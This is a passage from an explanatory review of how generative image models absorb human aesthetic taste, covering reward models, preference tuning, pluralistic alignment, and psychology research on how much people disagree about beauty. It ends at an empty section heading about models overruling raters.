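# Aesthetic disagreement among raters and how generative image, music and video models should handle it

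## How does human taste get into a generative model?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Two people can give the same model the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" and want different pictures. One wants something grey and grainy with a lot of empty sky, and the other wants an orange sunset and sharp detail. Neither has put this in the prompt, and people seldom do. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) points out that current systems treat the two of them alike.

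Two raters with different tastes will still agree about many pictures. Shared taste is the liking for particular items that people have in common, while private taste is the stable part of one person's liking that others do not share. The same distinction applies to music and video models.

A generator's basic training doesn't explicitly account for human taste. Developers take captioned images, blend each with random noise, and train a network to recover the image using the caption as a guide. The finished network can then generate an image from pure noise and a new caption. Developers introduce taste at four points around this process. They filter the training images, collect people's judgements of pictures, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predictions or further judgements to tune and grade the generator.

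### Filtering the training data

A generative model imitates its training images, so the choice of those images already favours some looks over others. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), Tencent's WeChat team began with about 5 billion images and kept about 0.6 billion. Much of the filtering removed small, blurred, duplicated and unsafe images rather than unattractive ones, but the team also built an aesthetic scorer. It collected comparisons between pairs of images from people or other models, turned them into a ranking, and trained a network to give each image a score that reproduces the ranking. The developers can then use the scores to decide which images go into which training mixture.

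*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a blunter filter. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, graded every picture from 0 to 100 for aesthetics (composition, colour and lighting, artistic expression) and separately for technical quality, richness of structure and match to the prompt. The developers removed pictures that had missing or illegible text or matched their prompts poorly, then kept the top 70% of the remainder by aesthetic score. A little under half of the two photograph collections passed all three rules. Any taste the filter applies comes from the grading model's own training.

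A single cut-off can also exclude a larger share of images from some subjects than from others. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) noticed in *HPSv3* that some categories, such as product photographs, score lower overall, so for their own collection they took the top 10% within each category.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

A rater is a person whose judgements of images, music or video serve as data. In some studies, raters score each item separately. Maerten and colleagues, for example, showed raters one image at a time and had them move a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Most datasets for tuning image generators instead use pairwise comparisons, in which the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. People use rating scales differently, and comparisons avoid this problem because someone who never rates an image above "good" can still choose between two.

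The dataset behind HPSv3 contains 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images. Ma and colleagues collected some of these themselves, with 9 to 19 people judging each pair, and took the rest from choices that users of the image service Midjourney had already made. Comparisons also come from Arena, a company with a public leaderboard where users compare two models' outputs without knowing which model made which. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 models.

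### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Tuning a generator can take more than a thousand fresh pictures per training step, far too many for people to judge. Developers therefore train a reward model: a model that learns from human judgements to give an output a score that stands in for human preference. A common recipe takes an existing vision-language model, adds a layer that puts out a single number, and fits those numbers to the recorded comparisons with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If output A has the score rA and output B the score rB, then

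P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that A wins 73 votes in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives 95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result as 2 and 1.

Training works backward from recorded votes to scores. The reward model scores both pictures in a comparison, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability that each picture wins. The training error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. Here the error is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won, and the larger error leads to a larger correction to the two scores. Over many comparisons, the scores settle at values that make the predicted win rates fit the votes as closely as possible.

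The formula has a term for each output but none for the rater, so it assumes that each output has one score valid for everybody. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions, along with transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), and adds that real data often violate them. The 73 votes for A in the example could come from a hundred people who all find A slightly better but don't always choose it, or from 73 people who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of tastes among differing raters, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more outputs.

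A reward model of this type is population-level, meaning it gives an output the same score regardless of who is looking at it. A personalised reward model, such as the one Maerten and colleagues built, gives scores that depend on who is judging.

### Preference tuning and evaluation

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the generator alone. The system makes several pictures for a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. Preference tuning goes further and changes the generator itself, training it to produce outputs that people or a reward model prefer. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the usual objective, which is to make the following as large as possible:

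average reward − β × KL(tuned generator, original generator)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned generator's outputs have moved from those of the original, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Without this penalty, the objective would let the generator drift towards any oddity that scores well.

Ban and colleagues applied this kind of tuning to FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs' 32-billion-parameter generator. In each of up to 150 rounds, they made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, scored them, and compared each picture's score with the average for its prompt. The update then made the features of above-average pictures more likely and those of below-average pictures less likely. Other methods, such as Diffusion-DPO, tune the generator directly on the recorded comparisons, without a reward model.

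People also evaluate the tuned model. On Arena's leaderboard, FLUX.2 scored 1133 before tuning and 1202 after. These scores are Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley-Terry formula to whole generators instead of single pictures and use a different scale. The tuned version's 69-point lead means it would win about 60% of votes against the original. Votes on Arena therefore both trained the reward model and graded the result, and in both cases "better" meant that more people chose it.

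### Taste, prompt-following and defects

A rater may vote for a picture for reasons other than its beauty. If the prompt asks for three apples on a table, a rater may choose a flat picture of three apples over a beautifully lit picture of two. A rater may also reject the prettier of two portraits because it shows a hand with six fingers. Aesthetic preference is a liking for how a picture looks, which is separate from whether the picture follows the prompt or has defects. A rater can often be wrong on those two points, because anyone can count apples and fingers.

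Preference data usually combine these judgments in one vote. Ma and colleagues, for example, asked raters to weigh aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence in a single choice. Su and colleagues argue that because the two images in a pair tend to differ in style, flaws and content at once, a reward model can predict votes quite well from style while hardly using the content. To test this, they gave models a single image with one correct and one incorrect caption, so that differences in style could not affect the choice. On a test whose captions arrange the same things differently, the reward model HPSv3 preferred the correct caption 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model without preference training. HPSv3 was better at predicting human votes, at 67% against 57%. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, but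 Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL, so it is uncertain how much preference training reduced HPSv3's caption accuracy. There is little doubt that it did reduce it, because Su and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained their own reward model from a known base.

This confusion carries over into the generator. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse, with more generic embellishment and fewer of the things the prompt had asked for. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned model's images to the untuned model's in 51% of cases, which is about chance. Adding a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the prompt's contents, with a penalty for unrequested extras where the prompt called for strictness, raised this to 64%. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, preference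 tuning alone lost to the untuned model nearly three times in four, while adding the checklist and penalty brought the win rate to 55%.

Developers have begun to use separate reward models for different aspects of image quality. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes several, each with its own human data, and *WeLM-Image* uses four, which cover match to the prompt, aesthetics, correct lettering, and a natural rather than synthetic look. But "aesthetics" in this literature rarely means taste alone. The aesthetic reward in WeLM-Image includes a detector for deformed structures. *HPSv3++* (2026) collected separate labels for prompt-following and aesthetic quality, but the aesthetic label covers plausible anatomy, clear faces and the absence of obvious AI artefacts as well as composition and colour. Its reward model agreed with held-out labels 88% of the time on prompt-following and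 79% on aesthetics. A larger role for private taste in the aesthetic label could explain this gap, but so could finer visual distinctions.

Defects in generated images can hide disagreement about taste. Almost everybody marks down a six-fingered hand, so raters scoring flawed pictures can look unanimous even when their tastes in colour or mood differ widely. Maerten and colleagues chose two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, partly to keep such artefacts out of their images, so variation in their ratings is better evidence about taste than variation in older datasets. Removing defects does not make scores neutral, because human preference data also inevitably carry the annotators' cultural preferences, as *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out.

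### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to design AI systems that serve people with different preferences or values, instead of one averaged person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that tuning to the average treats variation between people as noise when it is information. The paper focuses on language models, but its definitions also cover other inputs and outputs. The three forms of pluralism it distinguishes carry over fairly easily to image, music and video models.

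Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For "a lighthouse at dusk", the response would be a grid showing the orange sunset, the grey and grainy version, a watercolour and perhaps a woodcut. Image services often return several pictures per prompt already, but according to *T-DIG* (2026), a set of four to eight can look very similar, and people differ in the kind of variation they want. Someone also has to decide where the range ends. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, clustering the answers and setting a minimum level of support, but it is easier to see how this would work for policy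 opinions than for styles of picture.

Steerable pluralism means that a model given a prompt and a perspective, such as a tradition, a group or a set of values, produces something faithful to that perspective. A user who asks for a lighthouse "as a Japanese woodblock print", or who describes their own taste, should get an image to match. Ban and colleagues document a failure to do this. When asked for a scene in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, their tuned FLUX.2 drifted towards photorealism, while the untuned model kept the style. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steering by group also invites stereotypes when the label is broad. Fitting a single user well is a narrower goal than pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) classes personalisation as a neighbouring field, because accuracy about one person's preferences doesn't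 show that a model covers a population's.

Distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of answers. If 70% of some population would choose the orange lighthouse and 30% the grey one, the model should produce them in about those proportions over many requests. Maximising a single population-level score instead favours the orange version every time, because it scores higher. The nearest existing work on pictures concerns the people shown in them. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which a user sets target shares of skin tones for the prompt "doctor" and a language model rewrites the prompt into one version per group. The resulting set of pictures reflects the target. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) aims to match target shares for gender, race and age in portraits of medical professionals. Setting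 a similar target for taste would require data on what viewers like.

It would also require deciding whose preferences to match. Wu and Bodhwani give a small calculation that applies directly here. In two groups of equal size, 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer the orange lighthouse, so the overall split is even. A model that gives the first group orange pictures 20% of the time and the second group 80% of the time also produces an even split. It matches the whole population perfectly but misses each group by 60 percentage points.

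## How much do people disagree about which images are beautiful?

Psychologists measure disagreement about pictures by having many people rate the same images for beauty or liking. How much people agree depends heavily on the kind of image. They agree fairly well about which faces are attractive, but much less about which abstract paintings are beautiful. For ordinary photographs, shared and individual taste seem to influence ratings roughly equally.

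### What goes into a rating

Suppose Anna and Ben rate the same painting from 1 to 7. Anna gives it a 6 and Ben gives it a 3. Ben may be a harsh marker who gives everything low scores. He may dislike this painting while liking others that leave Anna cold. Or he may have clicked carelessly and would give it a 5 tomorrow. To tell these cases apart, psychologists treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + image effect + rater effect + rater-by-image effect + noise

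The image effect is how far a picture's average score lies above or below the average for all pictures, and it reflects shared taste. The rater effect is how generously or harshly a person scores pictures in general. The rater-by-image effect, or private taste, is how much more or less a person likes a picture than expected from the picture's popularity and the person's generosity. Noise is whatever changes when the same person rates the same picture again.

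If everyone rates each picture only once, researchers can't separate private taste from noise. Suppose the painting's popularity and Ben's harshness together predict a 5, but he gives it a 3. The two-point gap could be a settled dislike or a slip. If he rates it again a week later, another 3 suggests dislike and a 5 suggests a slip. With two ratings from every person for every picture, researchers can estimate the variance of each term, which measures how widely it spreads around its average.

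In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp condensed these variances into two "beholder indices", which Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain and apply. Each gives private taste as a proportion of private and shared taste together. With V for variance:

index 1 = V(rater × image) / [V(rater × image) + V(image)]

index 2 = [V(rater × image) + V(rater)] / [V(rater × image) + V(image) + V(rater)]

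If the image variance is 1.0, the rater-by-image variance 1.2 and the rater variance 0.8, the first index is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, and the second is 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. Only the second includes rater variance, which reflects how generously each person scores overall. That generosity counts as taste if some people really do find more beauty in everything, but not if they just use the scale differently. The first index is more relevant for choosing between two pictures, because a generous rater scores both higher. Both formulas leave out noise, so 0.55 means 55% of the stable differences, not 55% of all the variation in the ratings.

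The indices also depend on which pictures the researcher chose. If the pictures in the example were more similar in appeal, so that the image variance was 0.5 instead of 1.0, the first index would rise from 0.55 to 0.71 without any change in private taste. Leder and colleagues guarded against this by using pilot ratings to choose images that ranged widely in appeal.

### Faces, landscapes and art

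Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contribute about equally to judgements of faces. Leder and colleagues used the same procedure with 95 women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. Among those who rated by their own taste, the first index was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces, and the second was 0.79 and 0.44. Both variances in the index contributed to the difference, since the private-taste variance was about twice as large for the paintings (1.34 against 0.68) and the image variance was less than half as large (0.46 against 1.18).

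The other half of the women rated the same images as they thought people in general would. For faces, the average ratings of the two groups correlated at 0.98, so the women knew very well which faces others find attractive. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64. The first index fell to 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. A survey that asks people to judge on behalf of others will therefore tend to show more agreement than one that asks what they like themselves.

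In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared five kinds of image using mean-minus-one agreement, which is the average correlation between each person's ratings and the mean ratings of everyone else. Each person is left out of the mean because their own ratings would inflate the correlation. A value of 1 would mean that each person's ratings rise and fall exactly with the others' average, and 0 would mean that the others' average is no guide to an individual's ratings. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recalculated the values from the original data to plan their own experiment on voices, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*. The last column below squares these values, which gives roughly the share of the variation in one person's ratings that the others'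 average can account for.

| Images | Mean-minus-one agreement | Standard deviation across people | Agreement squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.12 | 72% |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 0.15 | 36% |
| Building interiors | 0.40 | 0.12 | 16% |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 | 0.18 | 14% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.17 | 10% |

The averages conceal large differences between people. Someone one standard deviation below the mean for artworks correlates with the other raters at only 0.14.

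Different people rated each of the five kinds of image, so Vessel and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the same people rated both landscapes and building exteriors. Agreement was again higher for landscapes. Each person's ratings were equally consistent for both, so noisier ratings of buildings can't explain the gap. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) describes a task in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep a favourite picture on the screen. Agreement was higher for faces and landscapes in that task too.

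People agree more about the beauty of faces and landscapes than of paintings and façades. Vessel and colleagues attribute this to the difference between natural things and human artefacts. They suggest that judgements of faces and landscapes affect everyday decisions, so people come to value similar features in them. Judgements of paintings and façades affect few people's everyday decisions, so personal history has more influence on those judgements.

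Later data fit this explanation only in part. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings by well over a thousand Australian twins and found more agreement about scenes than about faces, the reverse of Vessel's order. Generosity and private taste together made up 35% of the variance for scenes, 44% for faces and 69% for abstract images. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used data from 129 university students in Japan and China who each rated artworks, landscapes and fashion images. Other students' average ratings predicted an individual's ratings of artworks and landscapes equally well (a correlation of 0.48 for both) and ratings of fashion images slightly less well (0.43).

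Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the choice of images. Raters will agree more about a set of scenes that ranges from beaches to car parks than about a set of equally pleasant beaches. Abstract images produce the least agreement in both studies that compare them with faces, so that result looks fairly reliable. The gap between natural scenes and art in general is less certain.

### A stable average is not agreement

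In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) collected beauty ratings for 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes from 757 people in the United States, each of whom rated 225 of the photographs. They divided the raters at random into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.976. Individual raters agreed much less than these group averages did, with an average correlation of only 0.40 between pairs of raters.

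Both numbers are correct, because averaging cancels out whatever people don't share. Let r be the average correlation between two raters. In the average of k raters, the shared part of the variance stays at r, while the rest, 1 − r, shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The averages of two separate groups of k raters should then correlate at about

r / [r + (1 − r)/k]

If individual raters correlate at 0.40, the average ratings of two groups of ten correlate at 0.87, and those of two groups of a hundred at 0.99, even though individuals in the larger groups disagree just as much. Leder and colleagues give a more extreme case. Ratings of their abstract paintings correlated at only about 0.2 between one woman and another, yet Cronbach's alpha, a widely used measure of reliability, was 0.92. The formula gives the same 0.92 for a correlation of 0.2 and a group of 47. High reliability means that another large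 sample of similar people would produce much the same average, but it is weak evidence that any one of them would be happy with the result.

For the same reason, mean-minus-one agreement is always higher than agreement between individuals. It compares one person with an average, which smooths out individual quirks, instead of with another person. For a large group, it approaches the square root of r. A correlation of 0.40 between individuals corresponds to a mean-minus-one value of about 0.63, which puts agreement about Brielmann and Pelli's photographs close to agreement about Vessel's landscapes.

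To separate private taste from noise, Brielmann and Pelli had another 59 people rate 45 photographs twice. They attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to ratings that people didn't repeat. The 19% probably understates shared taste, because it averages the squared correlations between pairs of raters. A squared correlation measures how well one person's ratings, including their private taste and noise, predict another's. If a rating is a sum of the terms listed earlier, the shared proportion is the unsquared correlation, or about 40%. The raw ratings give a similar figure. Image averages accounted for 36% of their variance and raters' generosity for 14%, so excluding generosity, the shared part is 36 out of 86, or 42%.

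If the repeat ratings are treated the same way, private taste accounts for a little under half of the variance and noise for about an eighth. That gives a first beholder index of about 0.55, between Leder's values for faces and abstract paintings. Even this may be slightly too high, since people gave both ratings in one sitting and may have remembered some of their first answers.

### Lukewarm pictures and divisive ones

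A picture can get a middling average rating because everyone finds it middling, or because some people love it and others can't stand it. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) looked for clear examples of each. They asked people to submit photographs whose beauty was either disputed or undisputed, and received about 180 of each. Then 25 people rated the photographs in each collection from 1 to 7, and the researchers picked four from each with average ratings between about 3.5 and 4.

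The four disputed pictures show a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef. Their ratings clustered near both ends of the scale, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.2 points. The four undisputed pictures show a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house. Most of their ratings fell in the middle, and the standard deviations were 1.3 to 1.6. Pombo and colleagues fitted each picture's ratings with one bell curve, a mixture of two, and a mixture of three. Two curves fitted best for the terrier, the tacos and the painting, while one fitted best for all the undisputed pictures. For the coral reef, one and two curves fitted equally well.

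The taco image averaged 3.9 and the bookshop image 3.8. A reward model that predicted average ratings perfectly would give them almost the same score, though a user is far more likely to love or hate the taco image.

The experiment shows that some pictures get ratings with two peaks, but it can't show how common such pictures are, because the researchers searched for them. Twenty-five ratings per picture is also few for judging the shape of a distribution. When 52 new people rated the eight pictures, the disputed set still had the wider spread, but the ratio of its standard deviation to the other set's fell from 1.5 to about 1.2. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the most extreme cases from a large pool.

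Pombo and colleagues also asked the new group to estimate the average and the standard deviation of their own ratings for each set of four. People estimated the average well, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.64 between their estimates and the true values. They estimated the standard deviation poorly, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.09, which chance could explain. Members of the researchers' laboratory had looked at the two sets without noticing that one was more divisive.

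Part of the trouble is that the participants struggled with statistics in general. Their estimates of the spread of plain numbers correlated only weakly with the actual spread (0.28 to 0.41), and only one in ten could pick out a correct statement about standard deviation and variance. Either way, asking people how varied their own reactions are is a poor substitute for collecting the reactions.

### What private taste consists of

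In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined whether private taste consists of many unrelated quirks or varies along a few dimensions that many people share. Using ratings of 88 photographs of everyday things, such as a brick wall, clouds and an office, they scored each person's taste typicality, the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. This is the same calculation as mean-minus-one agreement, but with a separate score for each person. In two groups of 100 people, the mean was 0.66 and individual scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.84. People with typical taste in pictures also tended to have typical taste in everyday sounds, such as typing or boiling water, with correlations of 0.24 in one group and 0.33 in the other.

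Chen and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions that account for the most variation in a set of data. The first dimension accounted for about 46% of the variation in the picture ratings and matched taste typicality almost exactly. They conclude that tastes differ mainly in typicality. However, the match is partly a result of the method, because the first dimension will nearly always lie close to the average when most raters correlate positively with one another. The second dimension accounted for only about 5% of the variation, which is more informative because it should have been much bigger if the raters had fallen into two or three large groups.

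Typicality measures how far a person's taste is from the average, but not in which direction. So, as Bignardi and colleagues point out, two people can be equally atypical and still disagree strongly with each other.

Higashi reanalysed ten public datasets, with about 20,000 raters, to compare three ways in which people's tastes might differ. People might all value the same qualities but give them different weights. Some might dislike a quality that most people like. Or they might like particular items in ways that no general quality can predict. Higashi built a statistical model for each possibility, estimated a person's weights from a few of their judgements, and tested how well each model predicted the rest.

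Higashi found that some people care more than others about a given quality in faces, but found no reliable sign that some people dislike a quality that others like. Allowing for such reversals did improve predictions for art, using ratings from LAPIS, a public dataset in which 553 people rated 11,723 artworks. With 100 ratings to learn from, a model that ignored individual differences predicted a person's other ratings at a correlation of 0.43. Giving each person their own weights raised the correlation to 0.55, and also allowing reversals raised it to 0.58.

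Raters differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative art to abstract art. The average rater leaned towards figurative works, while 28% leaned towards abstract ones. The distribution of preferences had a single peak, so the 28% were the part of it on the abstract side of zero rather than a separate group. The pattern for photographs was similar but weaker. In one dataset, 29% of raters preferred still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that the majority liked.

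A person can be in the minority on the main dimension and still agree with the average overall, because other qualities count too. Only 9.6% of the art raters, and none of the photograph raters, had weights that, taken together, pointed away from the population's. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that nobody ran against the average.

Visual qualities still leave much of a person's taste unexplained. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (2025) predicted individual beauty ratings for the 900 photographs that Brielmann and Pelli used, by fitting features from image-recognition networks separately to each person's ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.43 and was slightly below zero for the least predictable person.

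### Do groups differ more than the people in them?

If most disagreement followed sex, age, training or nationality, a developer could deal with it by building a few versions of a model, but the data clearly show that most of it doesn't follow sex. Men's and women's average ratings in Brielmann and Pelli's study correlated at 0.94. Averages always correlate highly, so this should be compared with the 0.976 correlation between random halves of the raters. Dividing them by sex instead of at random lowered the correlation by less than 0.04. The averaging formula, applied in reverse, implies that two raters of the same sex would correlate only 0.01 to 0.02 more closely than a man and a woman. That difference is tiny compared with the gap between the correlation for any two raters, 0.40, and a rater's correlation with their own earlier ratings, which is close to 0.9. The one clear exception was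 photographs of nude couples, where women rated 12 of the 14 more than a full point higher than men did.

Higashi instead tested whether people's ratings predict their other personal characteristics. A summary of someone's art ratings accounted for 82% to 85% of the variation in how much they preferred abstract works, but contained almost no information about their age, sex or professed interest in art. Face ratings identified which of four groups a rater belonged to, defined by sex and sexual orientation, 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Age can still affect a specific preference, such as a liking for saturated colour, without explaining much of a person's overall taste.

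#### Training in art

Hume argued that practised and unprejudiced critics are the true judges of art. If so, people who know more about art should agree with each other more. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Warm, lively, rough?* with 50 art history students and 50 psychology students in Vienna. Each student twice rated abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales. The art history students agreed more about which works they liked, with a first beholder index of 0.81 compared with 0.91 for the psychology students. But they agreed less on several other scales, and Specker and colleagues found no consistent effect of expertise.

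Both groups agreed much more about how the paintings looked than about how good they were. Across all the students, the disagreement index was 0.34 for whether a work seemed warm or cold and 0.41 for whether it seemed happy or sad, compared with 0.86 for how much they liked it and 0.97 for how interesting they found it.

The exact values deserve little weight. The study used only three whole artworks, chosen to be fairly similar, and similar images raise the index. When Specker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 new lay people, the index for happy or sad dropped from 0.41 to 0.21, although the index for liking barely changed. The study also tested art history students rather than practising artists or critics, who might agree more.

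#### Genes and family

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genetic variants, with fraternal twins, who share about half on average. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins is evidence of genetic influence. Bignardi and colleagues first compared how closely two people's ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces matched. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Identical twins, who share a childhood home as well as a genome, therefore agreed only 0.10 more than strangers did. All three correlations are higher than Brielmann and Pelli's 0.40, partly because Bignardi and colleagues dropped raters whose own ratings were inconsistent and averaged repeated ratings.

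Genes had a clearer effect on how typical a person's taste is. They accounted for 36% of the differences between people for scenes and 33% for faces. For abstract images, the estimate for genes was zero, and the environment that twins share accounted for 29%. These estimates are for one population in one environment, and they concern how far a person's taste is from the average, not which pictures that person likes.

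General generosity was also partly heritable, at 26% for scenes, 32% for abstract images and 41% for faces. In a second sample of twins, the estimates for scenes and faces changed little after Bignardi and colleagues controlled for how they scored the same faces on a task unrelated to beauty. This gives some support to the second beholder index, which counts generosity as part of taste.

#### Culture

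Culture is the hardest of these to assess because most studies draw on a single country. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, 2025) recruited 4,835 people in ten countries, but the visual part of their study used rectangles, curved lines and pairs of colours instead of pictures. Preferences were broadly similar across countries. The average correlation between two countries was 0.84 for rectangles, 0.77 for curves and 0.84 for colour pairs. Squares were the most popular rectangles, and the golden ratio had no special appeal. Countries agreed on colour pairs mainly because people in most of them liked blues.

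Some preferences differed markedly between countries. Japanese participants liked straight lines, which were the least popular type of line in France. Countries also agreed much less (0.46) about how far apart two colours should be on the colour wheel.

These are correlations between national averages, so the high ones don't show that individuals agree, just as 0.976 didn't. A low correlation between two countries may come from noise or private taste within both, rather than from a difference between their cultures. Lee and colleagues found that where countries agreed little with each other, ratings within each country were generally unreliable too.

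The most recent comparisons of how people judge pictures have had mixed results. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* (2026) reports that people in distant countries judged the attractiveness of the same faces similarly, however much they used social media. For art, Higashi found that students in Japan and China disagreed with one another far less than the LAPIS raters did, though both groups had rated some of the same artworks. Using personal weights improved predictions by 0.03 for the students and 0.12 for the LAPIS raters. Among the students, 3.1% had weights that as a whole pointed away from their group's, compared with 9.6% in LAPIS. The difference between the samples remained after Higashi cut the LAPIS data down to the same number of people and ratings.

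Higashi cautions that culture is only one possible cause, because the samples also differed in age, recruitment and rating scale. People in both groups seem to differ in taste along much the same dimensions. A model trained on the LAPIS raters predicted the students' ratings about as well as a model trained on the students themselves (correlations of 0.52 and 0.51). The samples differed mainly in how much their members varied on those dimensions, so a dataset gathered from one group can give a wrong estimate of how much another group disagrees, even when it captures what they disagree about.

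## Whose judgements are image models trained on, and what happens to the dissent?

People disagree about pictures far more than the datasets built from their judgements show. Dataset builders decide who may rate, which comparisons to keep and how to merge the votes, and each decision can remove some dissent. Some of the dissent they remove comes from carelessness or confusion and some from personal taste, and the usual filters can't distinguish between them.

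### From votes to labels in HPDv3

HPDv3 is the set of comparisons used to train the reward model HPSv3. It extends HPDv2, an earlier dataset of about 798,000 choices whose newest generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0. Ma and colleagues added high-quality photographs and pictures from later generators, and had people compare pictures made for the same prompt.

Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, with a reported convergence of 80%. Prospective raters then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from the 600.

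By the binomial formula, someone who agrees with the artists on 90% of pairs passes this test 96% of the time. The chance of passing falls to 63% at 80% agreement and 24% at 70%. Someone who clicks at random passes about once in 170 attempts, so the test does keep careless people out. But it also rejects most people who look carefully and disagree with the artists on three pairs in ten, and a failing score doesn't distinguish them from the careless ones.

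Between 9 and 19 of the successful candidates then judged each pair. This step keeps all the dissent and makes it easier to see, because a ten-to-five vote shows a division that a single vote would hide. Ma and colleagues write that they set no fixed standard of acceptance because preference is subjective.

The next step discards most of this information. HPSv3 was trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%, although Ma and colleagues also mention an agreement threshold of 90%. Confidence is evidently not just the share of raters who agreed, because in one of their examples 8 of 9 raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98. This filter removes any pair that divides the raters evenly. The label for a pair that passes records only which image won, so the ninth rater's dissent is also lost.

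With panels this small, chance also affects which pairs are kept. Suppose a pair needs eight votes out of nine for the same picture to be kept, and 30% of all eligible raters would choose the less popular picture. About one panel in five will still vote 9–0 or 8–1, and the pair will enter the training data looking almost undisputed. If only 10% would dissent, nearly a quarter of panels will fall short of eight votes, and the pair will be excluded.

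Ma and colleagues filtered the older data differently. They trained a model on a hand-picked "golden" set of pairs, used it to select comparisons from HPDv2, and randomly sampled 250,000 of those. The final training mix of about 1.5 million pairs also includes samples from two other public datasets and 150,000 choices by Midjourney users, about a tenth of the total. The Midjourney choices preserve the most individual taste, because each is one user's own pick rather than a panel's majority vote. HPSv3 predicts a spread around each score, but it does so to account for inconsistencies and errors in the labels.

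The raters were 56% women, and 89% were aged 18 to 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers" well. That is a narrower group than the phrase "human preference" in the dataset's name suggests.

HPDv3's creators report an average convergence of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and take the higher figure as a sign of better construction. They describe convergence only as agreement among raters on a pair. It is probably the chance that two raters choose the same picture, which would be 50% if they chose at random. It can hardly be the share of raters who side with the majority, because ten people choosing at random would average 62% on that measure, which is more than HPDv2's 59.9%.

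Agreement among raters would rise if the raters were more careful, if people with different tastes were excluded, or if the image pairs were easier to judge. HPDv3 changed all three at once, so its 16.6-point increase in agreement doesn't show how much the labels improved.

### When models overrule the raters

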